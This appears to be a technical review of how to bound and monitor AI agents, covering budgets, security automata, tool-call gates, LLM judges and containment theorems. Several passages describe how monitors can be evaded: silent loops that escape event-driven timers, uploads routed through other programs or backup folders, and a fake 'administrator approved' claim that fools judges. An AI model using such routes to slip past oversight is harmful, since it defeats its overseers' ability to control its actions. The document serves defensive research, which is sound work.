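utilization = max(elapsed time / allowed time, c₁/b₁, …, cₙ/bₙ).

An agent that has used 40% of its tokens, 90% of its service calls, 50% of its rounds, 40% of its money and 50% of its time has a utilization of 90%, the highest of the five figures. An overseer that warns at 80% would already have warned about the service calls. It would not have warned if utilization were the average of the five figures, which is 54%.

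When an agent delegates work to helpers, the budgets it gives them must not total more than its own. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% for coordination and surprises. The parent divides the rest equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each task, or according to what the helpers request, with a cap on each request. For example, a parent with 20 dollars might hold back 2 and divide the other 18 among three helpers in the ratio 3:2:1, giving them 9, 6 and 3 dollars. If the first helper finishes after spending 5, the remaining 4 return to the parent's pool, which then has 6 dollars for helpers that need more. A helper's budget can therefore grow without increasing the total, so the counting argument still holds for the group.

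COINE 2026, a workshop on coordination in multi-agent systems, accepted the paper for oral presentation. The paper's four experiments are small and use two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

The delegation experiment gave 50 research topics to a chain of three agents with a shared budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report no violations of the budget rule in any of the 50 runs, although in one of them an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000. The rule limited the budgets the agents received, not what they spent, so a group can pass this test and still exceed its budget. The quality of the reports varied much less with contracts than without, but most of the difference came from a single failed run without contracts.

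In another experiment, the model solved 50 logic puzzles under three contracts. It solved 70% with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, 76% with low reasoning effort and 60 seconds, and 86% with medium effort and 90 seconds. The share of runs that timed out fell from 26% to 14% and then 10%. Reasoning effort and time limit changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it shows how much a tight budget can reduce accuracy.

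### Telling the agent what is left

An oversight layer can enforce a budget without telling the agent about it, but an agent that knows how much is left can plan. Foster distinguishes a limit, which the system imposes from outside, from a budget, which the agent can consider when making decisions. An agent with 1 dollar left might write up its partial results instead of starting another search, or ask for more money.

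Ye and Tan found their largest effect in an experiment where the agents with a contract could see their budget. One agent wrote programs for 70 coding problems, and another tested them and either approved them or asked for changes. The contract agents had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds per problem, and they received updates on how much they had used. The comparison agents had no token limit, up to six rounds and no usage updates.

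| | With contract | Without contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average rounds | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The contract group used 90% fewer tokens, and its token use varied far less from problem to problem. The token limit itself probably explains little of this, because average use was far below 50,000. The reduction must come mainly from the lower limit on rounds, from the information about the budget, or from both, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed. A fairer test would give both groups the same limits and show only one group the budget information.

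The agents with a contract also solved five fewer problems. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but with only 70 problems, this is weak evidence that the contract didn't reduce the number solved. In another experiment with 24 crisis-communication tasks, agents with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

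Ye and Tan cite earlier work with similar results. TALE, a method that gives a model a token budget for its reasoning, reduced token use by 68% and accuracy by less than 5%, but models often exceeded the budget when it was tight. Another group found that simply allowing agents more tool calls did not improve their results, while agents that tracked their budget made better use of a larger one. Telling an agent its budget can therefore help it use resources more efficiently, but doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the budget, so the oversight layer still has to stop agents that don't.

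### A bound the operator can read in advance

A preprint by Bhardwaj and colleagues derives the most a run can cost from settings the operator can read before it starts. The basic unit is a loop in which a worker, usually an agent, attempts a task and a separate check, called a gate, accepts or rejects the result. The loop ends when the gate accepts a result or the worker reaches its limit of m attempts. It therefore ends after at most m attempts, provided that each call to the worker and the gate ends.

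The proof is harder when several loops form a workflow. If the tests fail, the fault may lie in code that an earlier loop has already finished. The software can then reopen that loop and everything that depends on it, and give them all their attempts back. This is a refilled budget, and it could make the run endless. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore allow at most R such repairs in the whole run, and nothing ever restores this allowance. If the loops have m₁, m₂, …, mₖ attempts, they prove that

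total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ).

The proof tracks two quantities, the number of repairs left and the number of attempts left. Each attempt reduces the number of attempts left. A repair increases it again but permanently uses up one of the R repairs. There are therefore at most R + 1 rounds, counting the original one, each with at most m₁ + … + mₖ attempts.

If a workflow allows at most 5 attempts to write a program, 10 to test it and 5 to document it, a run with one repair can take up to 40 attempts and a run with two can take up to 60. A cap of 50 cents per attempt limits the cost to 20 dollars with one repair and 30 dollars with two. An operator with 20 dollars can therefore see before the run starts that they can afford only one repair. The proofs cover attempts and elapsed time but not tokens or money, so something other than the proofs has to provide the cap on each attempt.

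Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against giving each loop its own repair allowance, because two loops could then keep reopening each other. This could go on forever only if a repair also restored the allowances. Otherwise, the separate allowances would eventually run out, as the shared one does.

For elapsed time, a run with a limit of W seconds provably ends within W + G seconds, where G is the longest time a gate can take. The software stops the worker at its limit but lets a gate finish, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. In the released version, G equals W, so a run with a one-hour limit can last up to two hours.

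These proofs apply to the software only if it matches the design they describe. All 69 example loops included with the software declared a time limit, but for a while the software checked it only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds. Fixing this exposed another problem. In 65 of the loops, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but a real agent's median attempt took 48.3 seconds. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a scripted worker that finished in 0.4 seconds. For every declared limit, Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

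### Ending is not finishing the task

A budget can support three claims about a run, and each needs more than the one before.

| Claim | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends | A minimum cost per step, a budget that nothing refills and a deadline for each step | The last calls overshoot the budget |
| The run ends within its budget | All of this, and a reservation for the worst-case cost of each call | The agent spends everything and achieves nothing |
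| The task is done | A check of the result that the agent cannot influence | The check accepts bad work |

In tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a misconfigured agent returned no usable work on any attempt. Its loop used up every attempt and then halted, as the theorem requires. The theorem holds regardless of the worker's ability or honesty, so it guarantees that the loop will halt but not that it will make any progress.

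Their software ignores the worker's own report that the task is done. It marks a workflow as done only if the workflow's log contains an accepting verdict for every loop, and the worker can change neither the gate's code nor the log. They prove that every run that ends as done has these verdicts in its log. But the proof shows only that the gates accepted the work, and a gate can be wrong.

They therefore tested the gates by damaging accepted results so that they were useless and checking whether the gate still accepted them. This helped uncover 47 defects across 57 of the example loops, even though the gates had passed review. One gate accepted an empty account ledger because an empty ledger balances.

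After repairs, the gates rejected all 209 damaged results. Bhardwaj and colleagues doubted this perfect score because they had used the same kinds of damage to find the defects they repaired. They left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of damage that kept a result's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such results (23.3%). One gate accepted a data-processing agreement that had all the required headings and no text below them. The rate applies only to these gates and this kind of damage, but it shows that a perfect score is weak evidence when the same tests guided the repairs.

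Allowing more attempts increases the risk that a gate accepts a bad result. If the gate accepts each bad result with probability α, and the worker submits m of them, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, assuming the errors are independent. With α at 5%, the risk is 5% for one bad result and about 40% for ten. The true figure could be higher if the worker learns from each rejection what the gate checks, but Bhardwaj and colleagues have not yet measured this.

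## What can a monitor guarantee about a run whose end it cannot foresee?

A budget ensures that a run ends, but a program can do a lot of damage before then, such as uploading a private file in its first second. To prevent this, a monitor has to check the program's actions and block any forbidden one before it takes effect. It doesn't have to predict whether the program will ever attempt such an action. This works only for some requirements, depending on what the monitor can observe, prevent and compute.

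### Why stopping a program enforces only safety properties

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines what a monitor can enforce if it can observe only the steps a program has taken and the step it is about to take, and can only respond by terminating the program. Firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms fit this description. It excludes tools that analyze a program's text in advance, because they use information about runs that haven't happened.

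Such a monitor can enforce a requirement only under three conditions:

1. The requirement judges each run by itself. The monitor observes a single run, so it can't enforce a rule that compares this run with others the program might have produced.
2. If the run so far is unacceptable, no continuation makes it acceptable. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let an unacceptable run continue in the hope that a later step will put it right.
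3. If a complete run is unacceptable, some finite part of it from the beginning is already unacceptable. Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to intervene.

Together, these conditions define a safety property. "The script eventually writes its answer to a file" fails the second condition, because a run without an answer becomes acceptable as soon as the script writes one. "The script eventually stops" fails the third, because an endless run is unacceptable even though every finite part of it is acceptable.

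A monitor can still guarantee such a requirement by enforcing a stricter one that is a safety property. For instance, a time limit guarantees that the script eventually stops, but it also cuts off slow runs that would have finished on their own. Schneider points out that the stricter rule could, absurdly, permit no runs at all. The difficulty is choosing one that excludes few acceptable runs.

Several monitors can also watch the same program, each enforcing its own rule. A run continues only if every monitor allows it, so an operator can write several short rules instead of one long one.

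### A monitor with two states

To stop scripts from leaking files, an operator might adopt the rule that a script may not send anything over the network after it has read a file. Schneider uses this rule to introduce security automata. A security automaton consists of a set of states and, for each state, the steps the program may take and the state each step leads to. This rule needs only two states, which record whether the script has read a file.

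| Current state | Next step | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| No file read | Read a file | Allows it and changes the state to "file read" |
| No file read | Anything else, including a send | Allows it and keeps the state |
| File read | Send | Terminates the script before the send |
| File read | Anything else | Allows it and keeps the state |

Say a script requests a list of prime numbers from a server, reads a customer file, calculates for a minute and tries to upload its results. The request to the server is a send, but the monitor allows it because the script hasn't read a file yet. Reading the customer file changes the automaton's state, and the calculation leaves it unchanged. The automaton has no transition from this new state for the upload, so the monitor terminates the script.

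The results might have been unrelated to the customer file. The monitor can't determine whether they were, so it enforces a stricter rule than "never leak the file".

In the general definition, an automaton may be in several states at once. The monitor tracks the set of current states, Q′, and for the program's next step s, it replaces Q′ with all the states that s can lead to from any state in Q′. If this leaves Q′ empty, the monitor terminates the program. In the example, Q′ contains exactly one state until the forbidden send empties it.

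Some safety properties require a monitor with an unlimited number of states. A monitor checking that a variable always equals the sum of all its earlier values, for instance, has to store a sum that can grow without limit. Practical rules rarely need much memory, and the monitor rarely has to examine every step, because most steps don't change its state. Memory protection in a processor, for example, interrupts the program only when it touches memory outside its permitted area.

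The guarantee holds only if the program cannot change the automaton's state or transitions, the monitor can stop the program, and the definition of "send" covers every way of sending. A script could start another program that uploads the data, or save the data in a folder that a backup service copies to the cloud. If the monitor doesn't treat these as sends, it can follow the automaton perfectly and still let the file out.

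Even a perfect monitor of this kind can't make a program do anything. In another of Schneider's examples, the only action a seller may take after receiving a payment is to deliver the service. A seller who takes the money and does nothing obeys this rule. The stronger rule that the seller must deliver is not a safety property.

### Deadlines and the passage of time

Adding a deadline to "the script eventually exits" makes it a safety property. The requirement that no program waits forever for a shared resource, such as a database, is not a safety property, but it also becomes one if the wait is limited to ten seconds.

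But Schneider shows that his monitors still can't enforce the ten-second limit, because terminating a program doesn't stop time from passing. If the limit were ten thousand execution steps instead, a monitor could enforce it by stopping execution before the step that would exceed it. That would satisfy the rule, though it wouldn't help the waiting program.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this exception into the theory in 2012. They divide events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

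- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can observe them and block logins until enough time has passed. Only a login can violate this rule, so the monitor can enforce it.
- After each request, a delivery must follow within three time units. If three ticks have passed without a delivery, the run is still acceptable. The fourth tick violates the rule, and the monitor can't prevent it.

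"Enforceable Security Policies Revisited" proves that a monitor can enforce a requirement exactly when three conditions hold. Every violation must occur at an event the monitor can prevent. An algorithm must be able to decide, for every finite run, whether it could still be the beginning of an acceptable run. A run in which nothing has happened yet must be acceptable. Schneider's earlier conditions were necessary but not sufficient.

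The same distinction applies to two requirements that people easily confuse when they set a timeout. "The script runs for no longer than sixty seconds" is like the login rule, because the overseer can kill the script before it takes a step that violates the requirement. "The script returns the number within sixty seconds", which the user usually cares about more, is like the delivery rule. It is violated when sixty seconds pass without an answer, and killing the script can't prevent that. A timeout therefore enforces the limit on running time but can only detect a late answer.

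Whether a monitor can prevent an event also depends on its powers. A monitor that can take the database away from the program using it can end another program's wait before the ten seconds are up. Schneider's result doesn't cover this monitor, because the monitor can do more than terminate the program it watches.

A monitor can also usually only observe failures. Basin and colleagues consider a rule that many operators would like for agents: whenever an action fails, the system must undo its earlier actions in reverse order before it does anything else. If an undo fails, that failure breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent it.

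An operator may want to know whether a rule is enforceable before relying on it. Basin and colleagues show that an algorithm can always determine this if a finite-state automaton describes the rule, although the computation required can grow very quickly with the size of the automaton. No algorithm can determine it for every rule that needs a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one removed. The undo rule needs a stack, but whether it is enforceable is easy to work out by hand.

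### Why a monitor needs its own timer

In this theory, clock ticks reach the monitor like any other event, but a real system has to produce them. A monitor for an agent often runs only when the agent requests a tool call and when the call returns. When the agent starts the number search, the monitor checks the request and allows it. The search produces no events while it runs, so the monitor won't run again until the script ends, which may never happen.

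The monitor may contain a correct rule that compares the elapsed time with sixty seconds, but nothing causes it to check the rule during the silent loop, and if the loop is endless, it never checks again. The software that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested had a milder form of this fault. It checked the time only between attempts, so it caught the violation once the attempt ended.

The remedy is a timer that runs independently of the program. Basin and colleagues' model allows a monitor to have such a timer, an internal clock whose ticks the program doesn't observe. The overseer can have the operating system run the overseer's code after sixty seconds, whether or not anything else has happened. The timer and the code that kills the program must run outside the program's process, or the program could block them.

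A monitor cannot enforce limits on elapsed time by counting events alone. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes monitoring software for agents and tests it with an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may repair a system only if an approval occurred at most six monitor steps ago and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the system's state) at most three steps ago. The monitor counts one step when the agent requests a tool call and another when the call succeeds. No steps pass while a call is running, so if a call takes a week, a week-old approval can still count as recent. If the agent makes many quick calls, the approval can expire within seconds.

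Ferrando chose these limits only to test the software and notes that a real-time limit would require timestamps. The monitor can then compare timestamps when the agent requests the repair and see that the approval is old. It still can't detect the silent loop, because no event arrives with a new timestamp.

### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

Monitoring is one of three general ways to enforce a requirement on an untrusted program. The other two act before the program runs. Static analysis accepts or rejects the program, and rewriting changes it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares the three.

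Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable requirements, because it must reach a correct yes or no for every program in finite time. "The program stops within 100 steps" is a decidable requirement. In 100 steps, a program can read at most 100 symbols of input, so the checker can run it for 100 steps on every possible input of that length. Even with only two symbols, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 such inputs, so a decidable requirement can still be infeasible to check in practice.

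Hamlen and colleagues classify this method as static analysis even though it executes the program, because they include any trial run that is guaranteed to end with a yes or no in finite time. The distinction therefore depends on whether the check finishes before the program can have real effects. A sixty-second trial run in a sealed sandbox is a pre-run check, but the same run would have to be monitored if it had access to the user's files.

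If a requirement is undecidable, as "the program eventually stops" is, static analysis can only enforce a stricter one. For example, a checker could accept only programs that stop within 100 steps, or only those that come with a proof that they stop. It would then reject some programs that do stop.

Monitors can enforce more requirements than static checks can. An earlier analysis had concluded that monitors can enforce every requirement whose violations can be confirmed (the co-recursively enumerable class). "The program never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer" belongs to this class. Like the rule against deleting the user's files, it is undecidable, but a monitor can wait for the write and block it. A monitor can also enforce every decidable requirement that some program satisfies, by running the static check as soon as the program loads.

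Hamlen and colleagues show, however, that this class is only an upper bound. It contains requirements that no monitor can enforce, for two reasons.

A monitor's intervention may itself violate the requirement it is meant to enforce. Anyone can confirm a violation of "the program never terminates" by running the program until it ends. But a monitor that can only terminate programs can't enforce this requirement, because terminating the program violates it. Such a monitor also can't enforce "the program always writes a log entry before it ends". If the program tries to end without writing one, terminating it still leaves the entry unwritten.

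A monitor may also detect a violation too late to prevent it. Suppose a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program declares that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to a second program. The declaration should be true, but determining whether the first program will ever use the resource again is as hard as determining whether it will halt. If the monitor waits for the first program to use the resource again, the second program may already be using it by the time the monitor detects the false declaration.

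Rewriting a program can enforce some requirements that monitoring can't. A rewriter must make every program obey the requirement while preserving the behavior of programs that already obeyed it, under some agreed definition of equivalent behavior. It can insert a monitor's checks into the program, but it can also enforce the rule that a program must behave as if a certain secret file did not exist. A monitor can't enforce this rule because checking it requires comparing two runs, one with the file and one without. A rewriter can change the program so that the file is left out of every directory listing it receives, without determining whether the original program would have reacted to the file.

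Rewriting has limits too. If two programs count as equivalent when they stop on the same inputs, no rewriter can enforce "the program stops on at least one input". Hamlen and colleagues conclude that the requirements a monitor can really enforce are those that a rewriter can enforce and whose violations can be confirmed.

A static check doesn't slow the program down, and it finds a violation before there is anything to undo. A monitor adds some overhead to each step it examines and may stop a program halfway through its work. For some rules, though, a monitor is much simpler to build than a static check, which leaves less room for mistakes.

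### Monitors that hold actions back

Besides allowing an action or terminating the program, a monitor can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) study such monitors, which they call edit automata, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*.

An edit automaton can return a success result to the program for an action it is holding back. It carries out all the held actions when the program's actions so far form an acceptable run. Databases use a similar method for transactions, in which either all changes take effect or none do.

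Suppose a confirmation must follow every payment. A monitor that can only allow an action or terminate the run has to choose when the program attempts the payment, before it can detect whether a confirmation will follow. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the program issues the confirmation and then release both, so an unconfirmed payment never goes through.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce all computable "renewal properties", provided that doing nothing is acceptable. A requirement is a renewal property if an endless run is acceptable exactly when the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many points. The automaton holds back actions until the run reaches such a point, then releases them. It therefore eventually releases every action of an acceptable endless run, but releases nothing after the last acceptable point of an unacceptable one.

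All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually record an audit entry". But "the program eventually terminates" is not a renewal property. An endless run violates it but contains infinitely many acceptable points, because the program could have stopped acceptably after any action. The automaton has to release the actions so far at each of these points, so it ends up releasing the whole endless run. A monitor that can hold actions back therefore still needs a time limit.

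Ligatti and colleagues also note that a monitor can't hold back some actions. If a program sends an email and waits for the reply, the monitor can't hold the email and report it as sent, because no reply will come. It also can't delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens, such as an order to buy shares at the current price.

### Gates before irreversible tool calls

Many of an agent's tool calls have irreversible effects. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a July preprint, analyzes gates that allow, block or replace each call before it takes effect. The gate has access to the proposed call and the calls that have already taken effect, but it can't postpone a call.

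A gate is sound if no forbidden sequence of calls ever takes effect, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or changes a call in an acceptable sequence. A gate that blocks everything is sound but rarely transparent. Ray proves that a gate can be both for a given requirement exactly when two conditions hold:

- The requirement is a safety property that allows at least one sequence of calls.
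- An algorithm can decide, for every finite history of calls, whether the history is still acceptable.

To prove the first condition, suppose the requirement isn't a safety property. Then some endless sequence of calls is forbidden even though every finite initial part of it could still continue in an acceptable way. If an agent proposes these calls one at a time, the history up to and including each call is also the start of some acceptable sequence, so a transparent gate has to allow the call. The gate therefore allows the entire forbidden sequence and isn't sound.

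The second condition matters because a violation can occur at a definite moment without anyone being able to recognize it. For example, suppose an agent may never start a script that would run forever. This rule is a safety property of the agent's tool calls, since the violation occurs when the agent starts the script. But no gate can enforce the rule exactly, because it would have to determine whether each script halts. A gate can only enforce a substitute, such as requiring every script to start with a time limit.

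The second condition is easy to meet if the gate only needs to keep totals or record earlier events. In one of Ray's examples, a rule limits the amount an agent can transfer to each recipient per day. The gate stores one total per recipient and blocks any transfer that would exceed the limit. In another, the agent may not send anything after the user has revoked its access, so the gate only needs to store whether that has happened.

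These gates are weaker than edit automata because they can't delay a call. If a rule requires every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation, a transparent gate has to allow the payment, since a confirmation may follow. If none does, the payment has already gone through. Letting the gate replace calls doesn't change which requirements it can enforce.

As a basic test for mistakes, an operator might want to know whether a gate's rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can always determine this if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be compared with zero. This is because two such counters are enough to imitate any program. If the counters can only go up and the rules never compare them with each other, an algorithm can always find the answer. Rules restricted in this way can still cover spending caps, quotas and revoked access.

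According to Ferrando, for a gate to work, the surrounding software must send every action that has an effect through it, and must block the action if the gate fails or doesn't respond. The software must also handle decisions and their effects one at a time. Otherwise two transfers could both be approved against the same total, just as simultaneous model calls can overshoot a shared budget.

The gate must also distinguish an attempted call from one that took effect. If the agent requests a repair without approval and the gate blocks it, the attempt belongs in the log, but the repair hasn't happened. A monitor that treats the attempt as a permanent violation will block all later calls, including an approved repair. Ferrando's gate checks each new request against the relevant history, so the agent can obtain approval and try again.

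Ferrando tested two monitors on seven scripted workflows with 34 tool requests, 6 of them unsafe. One monitor checked the timing of approvals and checkpoints, and the other checked the content and destination of reports. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe ones. No language model chose the actions, so the test shows that the two monitors complement each other but not how they would perform with a real agent.

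### When the gate can misjudge a call

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to the questions its rules depend on. This is reasonable for "does this transfer exceed the cap?" but not for "does this email contain personal information?" To answer the second kind of question, a gate needs a judge, often another language model, which may miss a violation or block a harmless call. For a given judge, missing fewer violations generally means blocking more harmless calls, and no rule that uses only the same information can avoid this trade-off.

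A judge's misses add up over a long task, as a faulty check's wrong acceptances do over repeated attempts. The formula is the same, except that only a share q of the calls are violations. If the judge misses each violation with probability β, the probability that at least one gets through in H calls is, with independent errors,

1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

If a monitor has a miss rate of 1% and one in ten calls is a violation on average, the risk of missing at least one violation in 50 calls is about 4.9%. If an attacker controls the agent and every call is a violation, the risk is about 39.5%. Without assuming independence, Ray guarantees a total risk of at most 5% by limiting the miss rate to 5% divided by the number of calls, or 0.1% per call in this example.

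The operator tests a judge on known violations to find out how strict it has to be. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 from attackers. When the target was a miss rate of at most 5%, the procedure made every judge block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this. Only about half of the 35 attacks were available for setting each threshold, fewer than the 19 examples the statistical method needs to certify a rate of 5%, however good the judge is. The result is therefore little evidence about the judges' quality, but it shows that a guarantee requires a fair number of known violations.

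Ray also ran a small agent on 949 tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions in the data that the agent's tools returned.

| | No gate | Stricter gate | More lenient gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Calls blocked | None | 78% | 12% |
| Agent's tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks, but it blocked more than three quarters of all calls, and the agent completed fewer tasks. The more lenient gate interfered much less, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. The judges had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, so larger models might achieve a better balance.

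Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. In a second comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. The agent may respond to a blocked call by trying something else that the judge misses. An operator can't measure this effect by applying the judge to recordings of an agent that ran without a gate.

An attacker can target the judge as well. Ray tested 11 judges by adding a short claim to the text they read, saying that an administrator had approved the action. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of them. Exact rules about amounts, destinations and times don't have this weakness, as long as the facts they rely on come from a source the attacker can't change.

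### Which requirements can a monitor enforce?

In the table, "detect" means the monitor can recognize a violation once it has happened but can't prevent it. The answers apply to a monitor that observes every relevant action, can block actions or kill the program, and doesn't hold actions for later release.

| Requirement | What the monitor can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The script sends nothing after it has read a file | Enforce | It can block the send |
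| The script runs for no longer than 60 seconds | Enforce, if it has its own timer | It can kill the script at the deadline |
| Transfers to each recipient stay within a daily cap | Enforce | A running total is enough to judge the next transfer |
| The script returns an answer within 60 seconds | Only detect | It can't stop the clock or produce the answer |
| A program never uses a resource again after giving it up | Only detect, if it can't block the use | The false declaration becomes apparent only when the program uses the resource |
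| The script eventually stops | Neither | No finite part of a run is a violation |
| A confirmation eventually follows every payment | Neither | The confirmation could always still come |
| The agent never starts a script that would run forever | Neither | It would have to solve the halting problem |

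## Can a checker judge a program without running it?

A pre-run check accepts or rejects a program before it can act, so it never leaves a job half done, as a monitor can. But the check has to cover everything the program might do, not just its next step. How well it can work depends largely on whether it is allowed to reject programs it cannot judge.

### Harm that depends on halting

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the halting problem to a hypothetical AI that far surpasses human intelligence. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that takes a program R and its input D and always returns in finite time whether running R on D would harm humans. An overseer would block the run if the function returned "true" and allow it otherwise.

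To show that no such function exists, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I and performs two steps:

1. It runs T on I in isolation, so that T cannot affect the outside world.
2. It carries out an explicitly harmful action.

HaltHarm reaches the second step exactly when T halts on I. Computing Harm for HaltHarm, with T and I as the input to HaltHarm, would therefore tell us whether T halts on I. No algorithm can do this for every T and I, so no algorithm can compute Harm. The script that deletes the user's files after a successful search uses the same construction.

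Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that nobody can contain it with certainty and that, at best, an overseer must accept a small but nonzero error rate.

This conclusion depends on the theorem's definition of containment. A machine is containable if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm *and allows it otherwise*. An overseer that rejects every program it can't judge would never let a harmful program through, but it would fail this definition because it would also reject harmless ones. The theorem therefore rules out a check that is always right, but not one that errs only by rejecting harmless programs.

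In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge raised a different objection, that overseers have to judge particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers routinely predict what their own code will do, and they can write it to be easier to predict. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary subroutines, since designers could build even a very capable AI not to.

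Alfonseca and colleagues considered such restrictions. They argue that formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, and that an AI limited to these could not help with epidemics or climate change.

Coding agents fall between these positions. An agent that writes Python can run arbitrary programs, including code that an attacker has planted in a web page. But the overseer only has to judge one script at a time, and it can reject a script it can't judge and ask for a simpler one. Whether the agent remains useful under this policy depends on how many good scripts the overseer rejects, which the theorem doesn't address.

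### Systems that always halt

Another proposal is to build AI systems that cannot run forever. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) call a model aligned if a judge function J accepts its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary programs. But a neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations per run, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and apply J to each output.

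This makes the question decidable but rarely practical to answer. A 300-bit input, enough for 37 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore also suggest a filter that applies J to each output as the model produces it and replaces rejected outputs with a harmless default.

The earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), points out that an agent can lose this guarantee. The software around a language model limits the length of each response, but the agent's outer loop may have no limit. Melo and colleagues propose a step counter for the whole system, or a mechanism inside the model that forces it into a final state that no input can make it leave.

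They stress that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't ensure it. Even decidability may be of little practical use. They give 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable limit, but a machine running a billion steps per second would take about 38 million years to reach it.

Decidability also requires a limit on the input. Pérez-Acle describes a program that takes a number n, simulates another machine for n steps, and returns 1 if the machine has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. The program stops on every input. But it returns 0 on every input exactly when the other machine never halts, so no algorithm can decide for all programs of this kind whether they always return 0.

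The filter also has a gap when the agent writes code. J has to judge the script, which may run forever even though the model that wrote it always halts, so the script needs its own limit.

### Which rules can evidence settle?

Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that receives programs from an AI assistant and may read and run them for any length of time. The gatekeeper must support every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a program can check in finite time. If a script deletes a file, for example, the number of steps before the deletion is a certificate of the violation. Every violation of a "never do X" rule can be confirmed this way, but compliance can't.

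He then shows that a gatekeeper can confirm a rule about a program's visible behavior exactly when a finite record of events can settle it and an algorithm can list all the records that settle it.

A finite record can settle the claim "the script makes a backup before it writes anything", because once the script has made the backup first, nothing it does later can change this. No finite record can settle "the script never deletes a file" or "the script answers every request".

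Pérez-Acle advises anyone who needs certificates to write rules like the one about backups, in which a program complies by visibly doing something. This helps only if the action itself provides the protection. A script that makes a backup and then deletes every file, including the backup, still obeys the rule.

For every sound set of rules, one can easily construct a safe program that the rules cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and perform the forbidden action, so the rules would have certified an unsafe program. Because the rules are sound, no such certificate exists. The program therefore searches forever and does no harm, but the gatekeeper can never certify it. As with the halting problem, adding a special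 rule for this program doesn't help.

Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers, each 64 to 409 characters long. Each program contained the certifier's code and a little under 950 characters of additional code. The certifiers accepted none of the programs, and none of the programs performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

### Doing the opposite of the verdict

When a program has a budget of T steps, all these questions become decidable, because the checker can simulate the program for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no faster check, such as one that reads the code and returns an answer in a tenth of the time, can always be right.

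Suppose D is a checker that is supposed to be right about every program and every budget. We can construct a program d that works as follows:

1. It runs D on d's own code with budget T, without any visible action.
2. If D returns "permitted", d immediately performs the forbidden action.
3. If D returns "forbidden", d stops without doing anything.

If D returns its verdict early enough for d to act within the budget of T steps, D is wrong whichever verdict it gives. D can be right only if d is still waiting for the verdict when the budget runs out. "Permitted" is then correct, because d has done nothing forbidden within T steps.

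D must therefore spend a large part of the budget on d. Let t be the number of steps D takes, ℓ the length of its input and c₀ the few steps d needs to act on the verdict. On an ordinary machine, running D inside another program multiplies the work by at most some constant c, so

c × (t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀.

With a budget of a million steps and c equal to 10, D needs almost 100,000 steps. The program d can still be short, because a larger budget lengthens it only by the extra digits needed to write T.

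Pérez-Acle tried this construction on eight checkers, with budgets of 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 steps. For each checker, he generated the program d that does the opposite of that checker's verdict. Only the checker that simulated d for the full budget was right, and it was right at all eight budgets. It was also right about all 40 programs in a benchmark of ordinary cases. The other seven were wrong about their own adversary at every budget:

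- Two simulated the program for only part of the budget, one for half of it and the other for √T steps.
- One searched the code for the forbidden instruction.
- One always permitted the program, and another always refused it.
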